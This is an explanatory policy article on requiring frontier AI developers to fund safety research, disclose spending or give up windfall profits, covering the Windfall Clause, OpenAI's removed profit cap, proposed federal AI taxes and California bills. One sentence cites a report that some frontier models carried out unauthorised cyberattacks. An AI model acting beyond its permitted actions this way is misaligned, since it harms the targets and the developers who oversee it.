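# Requiring AI developers to put excess profits into safety work, or to disclose them

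## Why profits and safety spending are being linked

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several lawmakers and researchers want these companies to spend part of their gains on making the systems safe, to publish what they earn and spend, or to hand over profits above a set level. Those who want the companies to spend more on safety suspect that a company earning money from a risky technology may, unless it is made to do otherwise, spend far less on controlling the risk than the rest of society would like. The demand for handing over profits comes from an older worry about who gets rich if AI takes over much of the world's work.

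### Frontier developers and the research they do

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains and sells AI systems at or near the most capable level of the day. These companies mostly sell access to their models. Customers pay a subscription to use a model as an assistant, or pay by volume of use to build it into other software. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, use "frontier" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. They concede that the systems that qualify change over time, and that only a few developers can be at the frontier at once.

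California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power. Frontier developers have heavier duties if they and their affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

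The abilities that earn AI developers revenue also make their models dangerous. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models now solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Testing whether a model could guide a novice towards a biological weapon, before the public can use the model, is an example. Capability research is work meant to make the systems able to do more, or to do it better. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave senators an example of this: companies like Anthropic and OpenAI are starting to train AIs to do the whole of the research process and not only the coding. (Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads a small research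 nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.)

Safety work and commercial work can overlap. Schuett and colleagues list fine-tuning models on human feedback among the steps that companies already take to reduce risk. The same training makes a model more pleasant to use, and so easier to sell. This overlap matters once a law requires a company to spend a certain amount on safety, because somebody then has to decide how much of that training counts as safety spending.

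### Three duties and what they can be tied to

A duty to reinvest requires a developer to spend a stated amount on safety research, in its own laboratories or someone else's. A duty to disclose requires it to publish what it earns and what it spends on safety, perhaps with an outside check. A duty to return requires it to hand over profit above a benchmark, which is the return investors would need to justify the capital and the risk. The money might go to a government, a fund or the public.

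Someone can support one of these duties without supporting the others, because each can operate alone. A developer could comply with a duty to disclose by truthfully reporting that it spent nothing on safety. It could also return large profits to the public without funding any safety research. If a developer had to reinvest profits in safety but disclose nothing, outsiders would have to take its word that it had complied.

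Another question is what the required amount should be a share of. Suppose the law requires developers to spend 5 percent on safety, and one developer has revenue of $40 billion, a research budget of $25 billion and a net loss of $5 billion.

- Tied to profit, the duty comes to nothing, since there is no profit.
- Tied to revenue, it comes to $2 billion.
- Tied to the research budget, it comes to $1.25 billion.
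- Tied to compute, it comes to one-twentieth of the developer's research computing time, whatever that happens to cost.

The same percentage can therefore mean two billion dollars or zero, depending on what it is a percentage of. A share of profit takes money only from a company that has some to spare. But a developer that spends all it earns on building more capable models may show no profit for years, and those may be the years when safety work matters most. A share of revenue would reach that developer, but it would take the same percentage of sales from a company however thin its margins. The research budget tracks the work that creates new risks more closely than sales do. A share of compute would give safety researchers the machines they need to run experiments, whereas money helps them less if all the company's chips are already in use.

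Recent proposals already use some of these quantities for other purposes. Anthropic's framework for a federal law would cover only companies that make very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The thresholds only determine coverage, and no company would owe a percentage of its revenue or research spending. Including research spending is sensible because it catches companies that spend heavily before they sell much. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended a use of compute that is close to the reverse of a safety minimum. The state would be able to cap how much computing power a company devotes to having AIs do AI research, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

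### Why a firm might spend too little

The economic case for making developers spend more on safety starts from the claim that each of them, acting sensibly in its own interest, will spend too little on it. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) makes this argument and proposes making the companies jointly liable for one another's catastrophes, but the argument does not depend on that remedy.

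A company can lose no more than it is worth. If it causes more damage than that, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof", and this limit on its losses weakens its incentive to prevent very large harms. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. The measure is worth $10 billion to society ($100 trillion divided by 10,000). If the firm that would have to pay for it is worth $1 trillion, its owners can lose only that much, so the measure is worth $100 million to them ($1 trillion divided by 10,000). If the measure costs $1 billion, the firm has a financial reason to reject it even though the benefit to society is ten times the cost.

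In general, if the measure cuts the chance of a disaster by p, the disaster does damage D and the firm is worth V, society gains p × D while the firm gains p times whichever is smaller, D or V. The gap therefore opens only for harms larger than the firm. Friedman gives two real disasters for scale, Hurricane Katrina at about $125 billion and the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion for the United States. For the same invented firm and the same cut in risk, the sums come out like this:

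| Size of the harm | Worth of the measure to society | Worth to the $1 trillion firm |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| $16 trillion | $1.6 billion | $100 million |
| $100 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million |

The firm has a full incentive to guard against a hurricane-sized accident, provided a court would make it pay, but only one-sixteenth of the incentive it should have to guard against a pandemic. The argument therefore applies to very large, rare harms. It gives little reason to think that developers neglect ordinary faults, which their customers notice and complain about.

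Rivals can also use what a safety team discovers. Friedman points out that one company can use a software tool without limiting another's use of it, and that once a tool is released, others can copy it or work out how it was made. If five developers run similar systems and the other four copy the measure in the example, society's gain rises to roughly $50 billion, while the inventor's gain stays at $100 million even though it paid the whole cost. Competitors can also learn from capability research, but the first company to develop a capability can sell it for a while, whereas it is harder to charge anyone for preventing a catastrophe.

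Finally, safety work takes time, chips and staff that could have gone into the next model. Suppose the measure delays a release by three months, and a firm that waits alone loses $5 billion of business to its competitors (another invented figure). It would give up $5 billion for something worth $100 million to it. If all its competitors have to wait the same three months, it keeps most of that business. This is the main reason to prefer a rule that binds every company over a promise by one. Even under such a rule, though, the measure is worth only $100 million to each firm, so a firm free to choose would still refuse to pay a billion for it.

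There is some evidence that the people in charge think about competition this way. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, on why he stopped holding back on humanoid robots: "So you can either be a spectator or a participant." Kokotajlo told the senators that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other towards superintelligence, by which he means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

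Friedman's argument is based on incentives, with no figures for what developers spend on safety or should spend. The example overstates the firm's incentive to prevent harm by assuming that a court would hold it liable for everything it had caused. If the chance of that is only 50%, the firm's $100 million falls to $50 million. The example also understates the incentive by assuming that the owners can lose only their shares in the firm. Many own other companies that a catastrophe would ruin, and all of them would have to live with its effects on the world. Some chief executives plainly know this. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, AP reports. He and his competitors continue anyway, which is consistent with the argument about racing, but also with the belief, common among competitors, that the world is safer if they win.

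One reason to require spending on safety, rather than specific safety measures, is that the regulator may not know which measures work. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, but also that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Friedman adds that the technology tends to change before a detailed rule takes effect. A spending requirement suits these conditions fairly well because it lets the people who know the systems choose the research. But leaving that choice to developers also means the requirement guarantees only that they spend the money, whether or not the research improves safety.

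The gap between $10 billion and $100 million, however, is the same whether the firm's profits are high or low, so the underinvestment argument supports a duty to reinvest but gives no reason to base that duty on profit. It lends some support to disclosure, since outsiders cannot tell whether a company underspends if they cannot see what it spends. It gives very little support to a duty to return excess profit, which rests on fairness. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a very few companies end up with enormous AI profits, humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations along the way, and perhaps mass unemployment too, and should share in the gains.

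### From a profit ceiling to a California bill

Proposals to share AI profits came well before proposals for a minimum level of safety work. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the reference entry *windfall clause* credits with the original proposal, suggested that an AI firm might keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share the rest with all of humanity. In 2019 O'Keefe and colleagues developed this into the Windfall Clause, a binding pledge to donate part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI capped its investors' earnings the same year. In July 2023 leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It took effect on January 1, 2026. In September 2026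 three state legislators asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace development until safety research catches up, according to the California Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. The same month, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors. That autumn, California state senator Josh Becker announced the Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*.

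No law in force combines the three duties, and most of the measures that cover any of them are proposals or voluntary. SB 53 is binding, but none of the six main obligations that the National Law Review lists concerns money. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular risk assessments, but they may spend as much or as little on safety research as they please. Becker's bill comes closest to combining the duties. Developers would also have to report their safety investments publicly and undergo independent verification, but the bill has no provision for returning profits. SB 813, another California measure, deals only with verification. A California Senate press release describes it as a voluntary framework for organisations that assess AI systems and models, which is different from auditing a research budget. The Windfall Clause covers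 only the return of profits, and its money would go to the common good in general, with particular attention to the harms that AI causes. A company that signed the Clause and also came under Becker's bill would face roughly all three duties, though the bill counts a share of research while the Clause counts profits as a share of the world's economic output.

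## Giving up profits above a threshold: pledges, caps and taxes

The Windfall Clause would not apply to a company's profits until they were larger than almost any company has ever earned. O'Keefe and colleagues had good reasons for setting the threshold that high. A company that signs the pledge gives up none of the money it is making now. Its investors would keep all their returns from an ordinary success, or even a spectacular one. Companies can also agree to the pledge before any of them knows which will earn profits that large.

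Suppose ten developers each have a one-in-ten chance of ending up with profits of several trillion dollars a year. Before the outcome is clear, all ten might promise that the winner will share, because each is far more likely to lose than to win. Afterwards the winner would no longer like the bargain, and only the winner would have anything to share. O'Keefe and colleagues think the same is true of society as a whole, and expect people to negotiate better over who gets what while the economy is calm than when a few have become much richer and the rest resent it.

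O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated how little the promise costs a company that makes it early. They imagined a company that had, in 2019, a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in 2010 dollars. If it succeeded, it would owe $488.12 billion a year for ever. Money owed decades from now costs much less today, because a smaller sum invested now would grow to cover it. Discounting at about 10 percent a year, they valued the whole stream of payments at $64.9 billion, and a 1 percent chance of having to make them at $649 million. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave away in cash that year. (A flat 10 percent gives nearer $1 billion, so they seem to have used a slightly higher rate. The sum is tiny beside the eventual payments either way.)

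The cost stays this low only while success is unlikely and far away. For a company with a 10 percent chance of reaching the same profits in ten years, the same promise would cost about $188 billion. The argument that signing is cheap was therefore stronger in 2019 than it is for a company that now expects to make such profits soon, but pledges from companies in that position matter most.

### From world output to a payment

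O'Keefe and colleagues would divide a company's annual profit before income tax by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They would take the profit from the company's accounts and gross world product from an estimate by a body such as the World Bank. They preferred a share of world output to a fixed sum because AI might make the whole economy grow so much faster that a profit that looks enormous today could look modest in 2060.

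The rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its own band:

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these brackets as an illustration and expected a final version to differ. They put Apple's 2018 profit at about 0.06 percent of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. The only company they placed above the first band was Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. They found no company in history whose profits would have reached the 20 percent rate.

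Their worked example uses the same $5 trillion profit, in a year when the world produces $268 trillion.

- The first $268 billion of profit is in the lowest band, so the company owes nothing on it.
- The next $2.412 trillion is in the 1 percent band, which adds $24.12 billion.
- The last $2.32 trillion is in the 20 percent band, which adds $464 billion.

The company owes $488.12 billion in total, or just under 10 percent of its profit. The 50 percent rate applies only to profit above 10 percent of world output. A company whose profit came to exactly that threshold would pay about 18 percent of it, and one that earned twice as much would pay 34 percent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with a profit margin of 20 percent would need about half of all the revenue in the world to reach the threshold.

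Because the higher rates apply only to profit above each threshold, crossing one never makes a company poorer. It keeps at least half of each additional dollar, before tax. It could still gain by hiding profit, so O'Keefe and colleagues would require consolidated accounts and extend the Clause to affiliates, to stop it from keeping its earnings in a subsidiary that never signed. They admit that clever accounting or a refusal to pay might still defeat the Clause. People disagree about whether the Clause would also deter investment.

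The 1 percent band raises little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the pledge to be binding. The organisations handing out the money would also get practice while the sums were small.

### Holding a company to its word, and spending the money

The Clause would be a contract between the company and a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor would therefore have a legal claim to the money. Shareholders are the more obvious threat to the Clause, since they could complain that the directors had given away the shareholders' money.

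O'Keefe and colleagues think such a complaint would fail in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' judgment about what benefits the company, though they expect gifts to charity to be reasonable in size. They use the tax rules as a guide, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10 percent of its taxable income. The $488 billion payment would barely fit under that limit, and a payment from a still more profitable company would exceed it.

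O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by what it was likely to cost when the directors made it. They compare it to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, then worth about $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but nobody could have known in 2005 what the options would be worth. The comparison works well for a company with a remote chance of enormous profits, but it is much less reassuring for directors whose own forecasts, when they sign, show those profits arriving within a few years. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that a court might treat such an unusual contract differently.

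*The Windfall Clause* is less specific about how the money should be spent. Within the broad aim of benefiting humanity, it suggests that the money could pay for retraining or act as a kind of insurance for people whom AI has made unemployable. It leaves open whether each country or each person should get an equal share, and whether poorer countries should get more. It says the distributor should do as much good as possible with each dollar, answer to outsiders and give the people it serves some say, perhaps by letting them elect those in charge.

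A distributor with those instructions could fund safety research but would have no duty to do so. The money would also arrive too late to pay for testing the models that produced it. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profit that no company could earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI, so a developer would already have built those systems by the time the large payments began. The money could still help with the next generation of systems, or with the damage caused by the earlier ones.

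### What became of OpenAI's cap

In 2019, OpenAI made a promise similar to the Windfall Clause, and it replaced that promise six years later. OpenAI also helped fund the work on the Clause. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. It therefore created a company whose investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in. OpenAI negotiated the limits with each investor and expected them to be lower in later rounds.

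Somebody who put in $10 million in the first round could therefore make at most $1 billion. If that stake had grown to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have belonged to the nonprofit. The cap took everything above its threshold, whereas the top rate of the Windfall Clause is half. The threshold was also much easier to reach. It depended on how much each investor had put in, so the nonprofit could have started receiving money long before OpenAI's profits were a noticeable share of the world economy.

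OpenAI may have begun to loosen its profit cap before removing it. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, relays press reports that the limits were to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the reports were right, the limits would have doubled about every four years, and an investment that grew more slowly than 20 percent a year would never have reached its limit.

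On October 28, 2025, OpenAI announced a new structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same kind of ordinary stock and share proportionally in any rise in its value. Their returns are therefore no longer capped, although OpenAI does not mention the cap there.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It still appoints the company's board. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require average growth of almost 17 percent a year. Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent.

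Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger TheZvi argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to profit in a company worth well over $500 billion and came away with about a quarter of the stock. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, that may be a good exchange, because a right to everything above a limit is worth nothing if returns never reach the limit. But in 2019 OpenAI expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. OpenAI designed the cap for that outcome, in which nearly all the gain would have gone to the nonprofit. That is also the outcome in which the nonprofit gave up the most, because the Foundation now gets 26 cents of each further dollar, plus whatever the warrant adds.

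OpenAI's nonprofit did get its money sooner than it would have under the profit cap. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said the nonprofit now had a path to major resources before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. This is an improvement for anyone who wants to fund safety research, because the cap would have paid out only after an extraordinary success.

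So far the Foundation has spent very little of what it owns. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get or by when. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents in grants for every $1,000 of shares and share rights, although the Foundation had held the new stock for only two months. Nearly all of the grant money must have been the $40.5 million that went to 208 community organisations that December, which the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) describes.

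The Foundation's spending is due to rise quickly. OpenAI said in an update on the Foundation's work that it planned to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. In May 2026 the Foundation set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026).

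AI resilience is the part that might pay for safety research. Taylor defined it as maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks, and compared it to the cybersecurity industry that grew up to protect banks, hospitals and power grids from attacks over the internet. Work on keeping a model under its developers' control would fit that description, but so would software that protects a hospital from hackers, which doesn't make the model itself safer. The Foundation hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $25 billion will go to safety research as most people in the field understand it.

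The history of OpenAI's cap also affects how much a Windfall Clause can be trusted. OpenAI said in 2019 that it might change the cap as the world changed. When OpenAI changed it, the nonprofit that stood to receive the excess profits agreed to give them up, after nearly a year of talks between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A Windfall Clause with an independent distributor would be harder to undo, because the company would need the consent of an organisation with a separate board. But the distributor might also prefer a large block of stock now to a claim on profits that may never come.

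In October 2026 Anthropic pledged stock rather than profits, announcing that it would donate 5 percent of the company to a new fund for the public good, La Nación reported. The donation would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic goes public at a valuation of $2 trillion, as some analysts expect. Anthropic said the fund might help workers harmed by AI, perhaps through direct payments. The company's seven founders separately promised 80 percent of their fortunes to charity. As of that month, neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had published detailed plans for the money.

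### Making it compulsory

A pledge binds only those who sign it, and a government could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this might be better overall. They defend the Clause because it needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and because it can send money abroad, whereas taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. But by 2026, members of Congress were drafting taxes of their own.

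Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on systemically important AI activity, payable in stock. He released the text of his bill on June 18, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would tax sales. A windfall profits tax would come closest to a compulsory Windfall Clause. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of options for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, includes such a tax.

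| | Sanders stock levy | Casar token tax | Windfall profits tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Shares of companies with AI sales above $200 million a year | Value of AI usage sold, or AI revenue | Profit above a benchmark |
| Rate | 50% of the company | At first 2% of usage or 3% of revenue, whichever yields more | Up to the legislature |
| Stage | Draft text, without a bill number at its release | Introduced August 6, 2026, and referred to two House committees | One of 34 options in Ramzanali's paper |
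| Where the money goes | Direct payments to Americans and their living standards | Job creation | Up to the legislature |

**The Sanders levy.** The U.S. Senate's draft *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would have companies pay the levy by issuing new shares. A company with a billion shares outstanding would issue another billion to the Treasury, reducing a 10 percent investor's stake to 5 percent. The shares would go into a public fund, which could pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders' summary of the bill puts the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations, which would allow payouts of up to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

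A company would owe more tax whenever it issued more stock, although supporters describe the tax as a one-time levy. If it gave its employees ten million shares, it would have to give the fund another ten million. New investors would face the same dilution, so raising money by selling shares would become much more expensive.

Under the draft, the levy would also cover data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics, as well as the companies that train large models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the number of "AI companies" first among the plan's practical problems. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off the AI part, and the fund would take half of that part only.

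Axios also doubts that the levy would survive a constitutional challenge. The levy's defenders can cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the Chesapeake's oyster beds. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* recounts that the Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and argues that company shares would qualify too. That may be right about the form of payment, but the levy would take half of a company, while Maryland took only some of a company's shells, and a court might well want to consider the amount.

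The fund could not sell its shares to make the yearly payments. Sanders said the cash would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. A company with no profit seldom pays a dividend, so a fund worth $7 trillion on paper might have little to hand out for years.

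**The Casar tax.** Casar's bill would tax either the value of the tokens a company's models process or the company's revenue from AI, whichever brought in more. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually measure a model's use in them. The rates start at 2 percent and 3 percent and rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent on the U-4 measure, which also counts people who have given up looking for work.

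The loss-making developer in the earlier example would owe $1.2 billion if all its $40 billion of revenue came from AI. Casar's main practical argument, in The American Prospect, is that AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers. That makes usage much easier to tax than excess profit, which somebody first has to define.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The tax has some of the Windfall Clause's appeal because its rates follow unemployment, so it would cost companies little unless predictions about AI come true. The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted by Casar's office, expects it to raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about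 AI replacing millions of workers. Unlike the Clause, though, it would collect something from the start, including from companies that lose money.

**A tax on windfall profits.** This is the only one of the three that would spare ordinary returns. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The companies that do profit from AI, such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, make their money by selling the infrastructure or by distributing AI through other products. Except for Alphabet, which owns Google, the frontier developers that Ramzanali names would mostly have escaped a windfall tax in 2026. The tax would have fallen instead on their suppliers and partners.

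It might not have raised much from those either. Ramzanali cites effective federal tax rates for 2025 ranging from 1.4 percent for Amazon to 7.9 percent for Alphabet, compared with an official rate of 21 percent. If lawmakers defined a windfall by taxable income, the deductions behind those low rates would also reduce the windfall.

Three writers at the Tax Foundation, a research group, still prefer to wait and tax the profits that result from AI. They argue that this is a better way to capture AI's gains without making the United States less competitive, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. They were objecting to plans to end a tax break for data centres, but their argument also counts against the Casar tax. It makes sense if the aim is to share the gains, but anyone who wants to pay for safety work before the gains arrive has a good reason to tax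 revenue or take stock instead.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed parts of these ideas. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of models, which is Casar's starting rate, and called it a reasonable solution even though it was not in his economic interest. OpenAI's Sam Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", which Sanders quotes in support of his bill. The quoted line does not specify how much the companies would contribute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when *Fortune* asked whether they supported the actual proposals.

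### How much would go to safety

Almost none of this money is legally reserved for safety. Sanders' draft lists direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment as uses for the money, and Casar's office lists jobs. The closest thing to research funding in the summary of Casar's bill is $20 million a year, from 2027 to 2031, for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects work.

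The sums are large enough that setting aside a share for safety research would take little from other recipients. If Sanders' fund did pay out $350 billion a year, giving 1 percent to safety research would provide $3.5 billion and reduce each American's $1,000 payment by about $10. A tenth of the $1.2 billion that the hypothetical developer would owe under Casar's bill would provide $120 million a year. The sponsors left safety research out because they are worried about people losing their jobs and a few owners becoming extremely rich. Sending the money to workers and households is a reasonable way to address those concerns.

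Sanders' bill could also affect safety through control of the companies. An independent commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint as many directors to each company's board as those shares allowed. The directors would have to promote public safety, among other goals, even when this hurt the company's finances. With half the votes, they might be able to make a developer spend more on safety research even without an earmark.

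The draft limits this power through its rules on who can be a commissioner and how the commission can use its votes. The summary promises a commissioner with expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in the "development, deployment, or governance" of AI systems, so someone who had spent a career selling them would qualify. Anyone who had worked for a covered company in the previous two years would be ineligible, which rules out many of the people who know the most about frontier models. More seriously, the commission could not use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. This appears to forbid it from making every developer wait together, which might be the most valuable thing a half-owner of them all could do for safety.

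A tax could also fund government oversight of AI companies. Economists usually justify taxes on harmful activities as "Pigouvian", meaning that they make a company pay for the harm it causes others, so that it causes less. A paper on the viability of AI taxation, whose abstract appeared on TaxProf Blog, treats correcting harm as one purpose of an AI tax, alongside redistributing gains and losses and funding "regulatory capacity", the staff and equipment a government needs to supervise the industry. The possible taxes range from levies on unusually high profits to charges on particular AI activities. All of them have drawbacks, since companies may pass the tax on to customers, move the activity elsewhere or innovate less.

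Schuett and colleagues gave regulators' limited expertise as a reason to let developers work out their own safety practices. That reason would be weaker if a tax on the developers paid for the expertise, which strengthens the case for earmarking. A government laboratory that could test frontier models itself would not have to rely on a company's own test results. Oversight also needs far less money than cushioning mass unemployment, so even a very low tax rate might cover it.

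The choice of tax base matters more here than the rate. Inspectors need salaries every year, including years when the companies they inspect lose money and would owe no windfall tax. A small tax on revenue would pay them in those years too. But the agency's budget would grow with the sales of the industry it supervised, which might make it reluctant to slow those sales. Congress could also cancel out the earmark by cutting its existing spending on AI oversight. To prevent that, a law would have to require that the new money add to the existing budget, and Congress would have to keep that requirement in place.

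## Setting a minimum share of profits, budgets or compute for safety

A tax on AI companies pays for safety research only if a legislature sets some of the money aside for it. A minimum share avoids that step because the law sets the percentage each developer must spend on safety.

A minimum share of a developer's research budget or compute applies from the first day, because a developer has both years before it has a profit. A windfall tax might never apply. The minimum also grows with the company. If a developer doubles its research, the minimum for safety doubles too, without a new law. Every competitor gives up the same proportion, which matters a good deal if companies skimp on safety partly because a company that slows down alone loses business to the rest.

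A fixed share also leaves a government little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares minimum shares of compute with a more flexible system, in which outside assessors estimate how much risk each company creates and the government enforces a limit. A government could use that system against a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. A minimum share of compute applies equally to every frontier company, and a company either meets it or doesn't. A minimum share of money has the same advantages, as long as everyone agrees on what counts as safety.

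### Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act

Josh Becker announced his bill in late October 2026, the same week that Anthropic filed to go public. KALW quoted him as saying of AI, "We don't always know why it does what it does." He asked whether people would board an aeroplane that had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

Most of what a developer would need to know about the bill has not been announced. KALW reports no percentage, no definition of a "major" developer, no named verifier and no penalties. Even the bill's stage is unclear, because KALW's headline says Becker is about to introduce it, while the article says he is already doing so. Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, so Becker had probably announced the bill without formally filing it.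 In the same week he was hosting a forum with AI experts on current safety research and its gaps, so he may not have settled on a percentage yet.

The word "research" also needs a definition. A duty to dedicate a percentage of research to safety could refer to money, staff time, computing time or the number of projects. If the measure is the number of projects, a developer with 100 projects could meet a 10 percent requirement with ten very small safety projects.

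California's existing laws could fill some of the gaps. SB 53 already defines a large frontier developer by its revenue and the computing power it uses for training. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics of SB 53 worry companies will stay just under those thresholds or reorganise to avoid crossing them. A spending duty would give companies a much stronger reason to do so. If Becker's bill used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and required 10 percent of research spending to go to safety, a developer with a $2 billion research budget would owe nothing on revenue of $499 million and $200 million on revenue of $501 million. If the 10 percent applied only to research spending above $1 billion, that developer would owe $100 million after crossing the threshold, and developers with smaller research budgets would owe less or nothing.

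Becker could look for a verifier under two laws that Newsom recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither law covers research budgets, and checking those takes different skills. Who hires the auditor also matters. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Newsom's expert panel has recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself, CalMatters reports.

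A required percentage will have little effect if the penalty for ignoring it is too small. If a developer owes $200 million and the fine is $10 million, it will save money by paying the fine every year.

Wiblin explains that a law California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 by default. Making it effective on signature would require a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. The panel's recommendations, which Newsom published on November 18, are competing for the same legislators' attention. They cover safety standards, testing, shutdowns and limits on AI-run research, and neither Random Lengths News nor CalMatters lists a minimum for safety spending among them.

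Whether a California minimum would apply equally to all competitors depends on how far the state's authority extends. Brookings argues that SB 53 in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states. That reasoning works well for a safety framework, which a company writes once. A required percentage of a company's whole research budget seems more open to the claim that California is regulating beyond its borders, because the company may spend some of that budget in other states and countries. Wiblin expects companies to bring that claim against the panel's proposals if they become law.

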